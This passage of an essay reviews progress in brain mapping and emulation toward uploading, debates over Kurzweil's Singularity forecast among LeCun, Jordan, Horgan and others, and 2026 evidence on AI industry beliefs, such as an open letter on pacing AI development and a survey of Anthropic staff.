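Most of the progress has been recent. The table uses figures from MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the FlyWire project, and Finch's *Scientists mapped a fruit fly's 160,000 neurons* (2026).

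| Published | Animal and region | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm, nervous system | 302 |
| 2023 | Fruit fly larva, brain | about 3,000 |
| October 2024 | Female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 |
| June 2026 | Fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 160,000 |
| September 2026 | Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 |

The September map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, even with AI doing much of the tracing. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, half a million times as many as that map covers. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of mapping a neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images alone would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), though newer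 methods can compress such data by up to 128 times.

In mammals, researchers have mapped only small samples. The largest mouse sample is a cubic millimeter of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007 percent of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

The date a trend line predicts depends heavily on where the line starts. Between 1986 and 2026, the size of the largest complete map doubled about every 4.4 years, and at that rate it would reach the human brain around 2109. Starting from the larva map of 2023, the size doubled about every six months, which gives 2036. The faster rate overstates recent progress, because researchers had already mapped half of an adult fly's brain by 2020. Both dates also assume that methods developed for a fly will work on a brain half a million times larger.

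### Making the map run

A wiring map does not show how strongly each synapse acts, how each cell responds or how the connections change with experience. Scientists have had the worm's map for forty years, but models built on it still reproduce only basic behaviors. To fill the gap, researchers record living neurons, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons individually and simultaneously. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm, mostly at speeds too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice the figure is about 1 percent. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult, so researchers would have to infer how a cell behaves from its structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

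The most impressive attempt at brain emulation so far is a model of a female fruit fly's 139,255-neuron brain, which the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed in March 2026. The model controlled a simulated body that walked and groomed its antennae. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the behavior was 91 percent accurate, but also that the fly cannot form memories because its connections never change, a defect that would make uploading a poor form of survival.

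The walking is also less impressive than it sounds. The 2024 map covers only the brain, and Finch reports that a fly's legs do not need instructions from the brain before each step. Another program presumably had to turn the model brain's output into leg movements. The newer maps include the nerve cord, which should make a more complete test possible.

Kurzweil was most nearly right about computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would need 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so Kurzweil's figure is just below the range. Their memory would fill roughly 4,500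 to 9,000 of the leading AI chips of 2025, fewer than the largest data centers hold. Moving data between the chips fast enough is harder, and a more detailed model would need much more computation, memory and data transfer. Even so, researchers have already run highly simplified networks close to the size of a human brain.

### Knowing whether it worked

The Blue Brain Project found that size alone was not enough to simulate a human brain. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in a 2009 TED talk that he could do it within ten years, but the ten years passed without a simulated human brain. Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, by a filmmaker who followed the project for a decade, reports that after about three years the team had spectacular animations of a small piece of rat brain but little progress toward a human one. Markram then proposed a larger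 effort, the Human Brain Project, and won a billion euros from the European Union. A year later, more than 800 neuroscientists signed a letter objecting to its scientific vision and to his leadership.

The Princeton neuroscientist Sebastian Seung asked the filmmaker how anyone would know if the activity in Markram's simulation was wrong, and neither of them had an answer. There is still no standard test, which also makes Eon's 91 percent hard to interpret. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend checking a model's neural activity against recordings it was not fitted to, comparing its behavior in a body with the animal's, and testing whether the model and the animal react alike when researchers switch particular neurons on or off. Testing an upload would also mean checking whether the person's memories and character had survived, and a fluent imitation might pass a test based only on conversation.

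### How AI could help

AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper. The latest tracing software makes about a tenth as many errors of some important kinds as earlier methods, so people have far less to correct. Coding models also make it easier to experiment with the finished maps. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reports that a master's student using GPT-6 took two days to get the mapped fly flying in the video game Minecraft. That was a stunt, but similar help could speed up serious research.

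AI can do less about the shortage of recordings from living brains, since someone still has to run the experiments. It might learn to predict a cell's behavior from its structure, but researchers would first have to train and check it on small animals for which they have both kinds of data. If superhuman AI arrived around 2029, it could speed up all of this work, and on Kurzweil's schedule it would have more than a decade to do so. A complete human wiring map by 2045 is therefore conceivable. A working upload of a particular person by then is much less likely, because it would also require a theory of which details matter, and researchers do not yet have one even for the worm.

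## Singularity belief as a Silicon Valley culture

Gomes sounded more skeptical than LeCun about uploading. After LeCun told him that it would not happen "anytime soon", Gomes added "Or ever", and LeCun replied that nobody could say never while technology was advancing so quickly. Gomes also seems to have thought that the Singularity's popularity needed explaining, because several of his questions to LeCun and Jordan are about the people who believe in it.

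### Questions about the believers

When Gomes asked about the movement's "sociology", LeCun said that its popularity in Silicon Valley puzzled him. He answered partly with the sigmoid argument, which explains at most how an honest person might misread a trend, and partly by talking about Kurzweil. In the extracts in Rough Type, LeCun describes Kurzweil as a futurist who could be expected to hype the Singularity and who sells a lot of books that way. He grants that some of Kurzweil's products were somewhat innovative, but says they contained nothing conceptually new and that Kurzweil never wrote a paper that taught anyone how to make progress in AI. When Gomes asked what Kurzweil would accomplish in his job at Google, LeCun said that not much had come out so far.

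Walter Hehl, who commented on the Rough Type post, thought this too harsh. Kurzweil pioneered practical character recognition in the 1970s with a machine that read printed pages aloud to blind people, and Hehl pointed out that pattern recognition is a building block of AI. This is good evidence that Kurzweil knows the field from the inside, but it doesn't quite answer LeCun's charge, which was about ideas rather than products. Still, a person can forecast a field well without having contributed to its theory, so the charge matters less than LeCun implied.

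Gomes also told LeCun that researchers were often "extremely dismissive" of the Singularity in private and much more temperate in public. He asked if this was because so many powerful people in Silicon Valley believed in it. LeCun didn't say yes or no, but said that researchers have to be optimistic about their work without overselling it, and that hype from "dishonest or self-deluded" people makes this harder. He added that people with the resources of Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg have to plan decades ahead, which leads them to questions like the Singularity. This is the nearest he came to explaining the movement's popularity. The explanation is charitable, and LeCun worked for Zuckerberg's company at the time.

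A blogger writing as daemonmaker (2014) described the same private contempt, reporting that many people they had met in AI thought Singularity believers were "just crackpots". The blogger agreed that the movement had more than its share of crackpots, but thought the subject still deserved sound argument. Two anecdotes can't establish what most researchers thought. But if Gomes was right, public statements from those years make researchers look more open to the Singularity than they were.

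Gomes asked Jordan whether his opinion of a self-declared believer in the Singularity would "go up or down". Jordan said that luckily he never ran into such people. "Oh, come on," said Gomes. Jordan insisted that he lived among engineers and mathematicians, and said a believer would entertain him the way science fiction does. He described the subject as partly philosophy, about how societies and individuals change, and partly literature, which thinks through the consequences of a new technology. As far as he could tell, it produced no algorithmic ideas that would help researchers make progress.

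That is a good reason for a machine-learning researcher to ignore the Singularity at work, but it is no reason to think the forecast is false, and Jordan did not say it was. Forecasts of steel production, for example, can be accurate without helping anyone make steel.

### Jordan's complaint about the interview

On 22 October 2014 Jordan published a complaint about the interview on the blog of Berkeley's AMP Lab. The next day Domagoj (2014) shared the link on a university mailing list, in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*, and commented that the magazine had apparently misrepresented Jordan's views. Lev-Ari (2014) reprinted the complaint in full in *Michael I. Jordan*.

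Jordan objected mainly to the headline, which included the phrase "the Delusions of Big Data and Other Huge Engineering Efforts". He had not seen it before publication, and he believed almost the opposite, that big data was transformative and a huge engineering challenge. He also disowned the phrase "Big-data boondoggles" in the subheading. The opening paragraph attributed to him the view that chips based on the brain were "likely to prove a fool's errand". Jordan said he had neither used the phrase nor thought this. He considered such chips reasonable and even exciting to explore, although he would have worked out the algorithms first.

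His complaint mentioned the Singularity in only one sentence. He named it, along with quantum computing, as an area in which "no one in their right mind" would take him for an expert, and said that by then he was glad the hour was nearly over. He acknowledged that the core of the article was "actually me in my own words", and he did not withdraw his answer or claim that Gomes had misquoted him. But because he disclaimed authority on the subject, his answer should count as an intelligent outsider's opinion and carry less weight than his remarks on backpropagation and artificial neurons, where he plainly is an expert.

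Gomes replied in the comments on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, under a post in which a contributor named Bob had taken Jordan's side. He wrote that he had taped the interview, edited a transcript and sent it to Jordan, who returned it with a few minor corrections. Jordan had approved everything except the headline, which an editor at the magazine wrote, and the opening paragraph, which Gomes wrote. Gomes defended both, listing remarks such as Jordan's prediction of a "big-data winter", but said that changing "a word or two" would have avoided the dispute. Gelman then added a note to the post saying that the story was perhaps not so clear.

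Gomes has the stronger case about the transcript, but Jordan has the stronger one about the framing. Jordan did say that the chip designers' hopes rested on faith and that he saw no clear reason for them to come true, but calling the work a likely fool's errand goes further. He had also predicted that the big-data field would survive any winter because "it's real, and it's needed", which the headline's "Delusions" obscures. Jordan's answers are therefore a better guide to his views than the opening paragraph, which is Gomes's reading of them.

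### The comparison with religion

Other writers went beyond Gomes's sociological questions and compared the movement to a religion. The science journalist John Horgan called it a cult in *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American polemic against a friendly New York Times article on Kurzweil. He repeated the joke that the Singularity is the "rapture of the geeks" and described the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as a revival meeting. He noted that Kurzweil hoped to live for hundreds of years and resurrect his father, had started a company selling longevity supplements, and had helped found Singularity University, where some courses cost as much as $25,000. Horgan wondered whether Kurzweil still believed his forecast or was just selling things.

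Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more careful comparison in a 2008 article and a 2010 book. He read popular works by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others alongside ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, and found a common pattern. Both groups of writers feel out of place in the world, expect a far better one to replace it, and think people will need new bodies to live there, which God provides in the ancient texts and engineers provide in the modern ones. Geraci examines where these hopes come from and what they do for people, not whether the machines will arrive.

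Kurzweil had already argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that being a singularitarian was a matter of understanding rather than faith, though he agreed that the trends he described raise questions about death and purpose that religions have always tried to answer. Singularity Hub, a website sympathetic to the movement, called for better critics. Allen and Greaves met that fair request with their argument about software.

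Horgan also made an argument that didn't depend on the word "cult". Kurzweil had written that the brain must be far simpler than it looks, because the genome containing its design compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding deeper levels of complexity, and that ten years after the first draft of the human genome, doctors had gained very little from it. Kurzweil's figure limits the size of the instructions for growing a brain. It is a much weaker guide to how hard the finished brain is to understand, because short instructions can produce a very complicated result, which learning then changes further. Horgan was right on this point, since researchers still can't fully explain a worm with 302 neurons.

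The religious comparison is more useful as a warning about how people hold a belief. People who treat every result as confirmation are no longer forecasting, whatever they believe in. Kurzweil is open to some criticism here, because in 2024 he still said the Singularity was on schedule after his own hardware curve had slowed. But he also attaches dates to his predictions so that other people can check them, and several of those dates have come to look more plausible.

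### What a motive can show

Horgan and LeCun both suggested that Kurzweil had something to sell. In KDnuggets, LeCun added that futurists may make bold predictions in the hope of making them come true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the effect of learning this about a speaker:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × P(speaker says it, if true) / P(speaker says it, if false)

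Suppose a reader gives a forecast a one-in-five chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. An expert then endorses it, and the reader thinks the expert is four times as likely to do so if the forecast is true as if it is false. The odds become even. The reader then learns that the expert sells books about the forecast and would have endorsed it whether or not it was true. The endorsement no longer counts as evidence, so the reader goes back to one in five. To go lower, the reader needs evidence about the technology.

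Skeptics can also gain from their views. At VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, LeCun said that people who expect larger versions of large language models (LLMs) to lead to superintelligence are "LLM pilled", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He argued that the laboratories hire the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk being different. This answers Gomes's question about sociology better than LeCun's reply in 2015 did. But LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is now pursuing another approach and stands to gain if he is right. Skepticism has a market in journalism as well. Jordan thought the magazine had chosen its skeptical headline to attract an audience.

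A record of past forecasts is better evidence than a motive. LeCun told KDnuggets in 2014 that AI researchers had repeatedly underestimated the difficulty of their task. He said each new method felt like an open highway, but researchers were driving in thick fog toward a brick wall. He listed five earlier waves of enthusiasm, starting with perceptrons, that had ended in a backlash, and thought deep learning might end the same way. The warning was sensible, and LeCun had helped to develop deep learning himself. Twelve years later deep learning is still producing advances, so the earlier waves were a poor guide to this one. Despite his warning, LeCun said in the same interview that people would eventually build machines that rival human intelligence.

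### Where these beliefs stand in 2026

Jordan said in 2014 that he never met believers, but on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build leading AI models published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter on automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as one of them. OpenAI also backed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development may at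 some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it.

These people take seriously Good's idea that machines might improve themselves faster and faster. Signing such a letter requires only a belief that governments should prepare for this acceleration, not confidence that it will happen. Signers also need not expect uploading, a merger with machines or a Singularity in 2045.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) measured how far the industry's expectations differ from the public's. For Anthropic, they surveyed 1,334 of the company's staff and 10,980 US adults in August.

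| | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | over half | 5% of workers |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. They also reasoned alike, since in both groups people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that the researchers attributed the disagreement to different experience of AI rather than different theories of the economy. The researchers also ran each person's answers through an economic model, which gave median US growth in 2030 of 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for the public. At the staff's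 rate, the economy would double in under four and a half years, which is close to the kind of acceleration that Norvig found no sign of in 2007.

Experience probably explains some of the gap, because Anthropic's employees use AI intensively and report saving more time with it. Selection may also explain some of it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. People who expect little from AI also have less reason to apply. The company also has its own culture. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), reports that Amodei's essays, memos and talks have established a "constellation of beliefs" there, and that staff jokingly call the talks "Dario Vision Quests". The survey can't separate these causes. It also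 included no question about the Singularity, and a Nobel-level discovery is a lower threshold than superhuman AI.

Anthropic employees who own shares also have a financial reason to expect great things from AI. The company went public in November 2026 and was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, though its value later fell toward $1 trillion. But Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and on the day of the listing more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, demanding a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from his research job at Anthropic in September over safety. Salesmanship can't explain his resignation, which is good evidence that he sincerely took the prospect of more powerful AI seriously, though he could still be wrong about what it will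 do.
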